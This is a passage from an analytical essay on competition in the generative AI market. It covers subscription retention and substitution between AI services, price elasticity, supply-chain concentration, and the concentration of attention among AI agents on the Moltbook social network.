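Card payment data include ordinary subscribers, whom OpenRouter's data leave out. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) examined 114 billion transactions by 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Nearly all of them had basic plans at $30 a month or less, so the heavy spenders found in other card data are a small minority.

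Depending on the company, 20% to 45% of AI subscribers are still paying a year after they start, while 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026) puts the figure for Netflix and Spotify near 70%. OpenAI keeps 77% of its new subscribers after one month and about 45% after a year. If every subscriber had the same 23% chance of leaving each month, only about 4% would remain after a year. Subscribers must therefore differ a lot, with many trying the service briefly and others staying.

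Low retention could mean that people switch companies or stop paying for AI altogether. In the month when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, the share of users who move to that company or renew with it rises by about 25%, according to 凤凰网.

To measure how interchangeable the services are, Egan and colleagues build on a demand model that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007. Consumers can buy any combination of services, or none. With two services, A and B, the value of having both is

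value of both = value of A + value of B + Γ.

If Γ (gamma) is positive, the services are complements, so having one makes the other more useful. If Γ is negative, they are substitutes, so a person who already has one gains less from the other.

Suppose A is worth $30 a month to someone, B is worth $28, and each costs $20. If Γ is zero, this person buys both, and would keep buying A until its price rose above $30. If Γ is −$25, the two together are worth only $33, less than their combined price of $40, so the person buys only A. A's price can now rise only to $22, because above that B is the better deal.

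Close substitutes therefore weaken Rosen's superstar effect. In the example, A wins the customer but can charge only $2 more than B. With ten million such customers, A's advantage would be worth $20 million a month, compared with $100 million if B did not compete for them.

People may pay for two AI services because they see them as complements, or because they like AI more than others do. Following the same consumers over time helps separate the two explanations. Someone who alternates between ChatGPT and Claude but seldom pays for both at once probably likes AI in general and treats the two as substitutes. Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers' tastes differ mostly in how much they like AI in general. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between consumers' tastes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services.

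The estimated price elasticity is about −4.6, so a company that raises its price by 1% loses roughly 4.6% of its subscribers. Anthropic's researchers found a much weaker response to cost across tasks, but the two results are compatible because a consumer can leave one company without using less AI. If a company faced this elasticity and set its most profitable price, as firms do in Melitz's model, it would charge about 1.28 times the cost of serving one more subscriber.

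Close substitutes limit the price the leader can charge, but it can still have most of the customers. In April 2026, 2.4% of consumers paid OpenAI, more than four-fifths of all payers, while 0.5% paid Anthropic. ChatGPT also leads in Britain, where about one adult in 20 pays for AI, although Claude is gaining quickly, according to the University of Warwick's *UK’s AI subscription surge*. If one company stayed clearly ahead in quality, having close substitutes would help it attract more users, just as a higher σ increases concentration in Melitz's model. Egan and colleagues expect consumers to keep much of the benefit because the leading models have so far become more alike in capability.

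The card data exclude free users and business accounts, and the main analysis keeps only 82 million consumers whose cards were in regular use (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). A person who cancels may return later or pay another way, so true loyalty may be higher than the data suggest.

App-store data seem to conflict with the finding that services are close substitutes. A study of seven AI assistants, which the University of Maryland's *Cybersecurity Budgeting* page summarises, found that major launches up to December 2025 coincided with growth for the whole category and took few users from rivals. But people may install several free apps and still pay for only one assistant, because a second subscription costs perhaps $20 a month.

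### Concentration among suppliers

Developers that compete strongly may still all depend on the same suppliers. If five developers of equal size rented all their computing from one cloud company, H would be 2,000 for models and 10,000 for cloud computing. A fault or a price rise at the cloud company would affect every model, and customers could not avoid it by switching developers.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) trace these dependencies in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They began with 36 large model developers and searched Google for documents about each one, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplies, finances, owns or works with whom. The dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers.

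More than half of these organisations appear only once or twice, so the number of recorded links per organisation is very uneven. This is weak evidence of economic concentration. The search started from large developers, so it mostly finds links around them, and the press writes more about famous companies. Private contracts are missing. The number of links also doesn't show how much money a deal involves or whether a customer could find another supplier. The map is more useful for finding possible bottlenecks than for calculating market shares.

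### Does popularity feed on itself?

Early leaders among model versions on OpenRouter lose half their share in three months. They would mostly stay ahead if users copied earlier choices, making popular versions more popular, as in Simon's process for words. Popularity may help companies more than it helps individual versions, because revenue pays for the next model and conversations with users can help train it. Egan and colleagues suggest that consumer subscriptions may matter especially for training, since companies generally don't train on business customers' data.

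Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and works like Reddit, is another place to look for such feedback. Agents write posts, comment and vote, and the site can rank posts by votes, so a post that is already popular is easier to find.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents in the site's first eight months. It reports density exponents (α), which are one higher than ζ. The table converts them to ζ and adds the figures the paper cites for people on Reddit.

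| Quantity | ζ on Moltbook | ζ on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | 1.22 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Subscribers per community | 1.40 | 0.86 |
| Posts per community | 0.54 | – |

Both comparable exponents are higher on Moltbook, so attention was less concentrated among agents than among people. The fit for comments uses only posts with at least 100 comments. The comment counts for these posts were consistent with Zipf's law during the launch, but a lognormal distribution fitted better over the full eight months.

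The way posts age may help explain the change. In Simon's process, old and new words have the same expected percentage growth. On Moltbook, a post's percentage growth rate was inversely proportional to its age to the power 1.23, so a ten-hour-old post grew about 17 times more slowly than a one-hour-old one. A post's size therefore compounds for only a limited time, which tends to make the distribution of final sizes closer to a lognormal. De Marzo and colleagues do not test this explanation, and other changes on the site, such as the steep fall in the number of active agents, could also have altered the curve.

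Upvotes were spread far more unequally than posts. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied 15,083 accounts active in the first 12 days. The Gini coefficient was 0.60 for posts per account and 0.992 for upvotes received, with the top 1% of accounts getting 97% of upvotes. Even without the top 1%, the coefficient for upvotes was 0.79.

Agents that joined early received far more upvotes. The earliest quarter averaged 1,692 and the latest quarter 1.9, with medians of 21 and 1. Copying would produce this pattern, but Price and colleagues don't treat it as proof, because early accounts also had more time to collect votes, less competition and perhaps more skilled owners. If votes arrived at a steady rate, an account ten times as old would have ten times as many, so time alone could explain much of the gap in medians but not the gap in averages.

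The agents in the eight-month study all ran on the same software framework, OpenClaw. In the early data, accounts differed much less in how much they posted than in how many votes they received. This suggests that very unequal attention doesn't require equally large differences in ability or effort. But the agents' owners gave them different instructions and goals, and some agents may have written better posts.

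Moltbook is also a poor sample of independent agents. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each, and the site had no reliable way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. The most popular post in the early data had 886,840 upvotes, about seven times the number of agents that posted or commented in the busiest week. Most of those votes must have come from accounts that did not post or comment, or from repeated voting.

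Spam affects the comments in a similar way. De Marzo and colleagues removed 33,578 flooded posts, which were 0.8% of the total but had about half of all stored comments. They also excluded the five default communities from the community figures. Both decisions are sensible, but they remove many of the largest units, which strongly influence any estimate of the tail. An experiment could test for copying more directly by giving randomly chosen new posts a few extra votes and measuring whether they then attracted more votes than similar posts.
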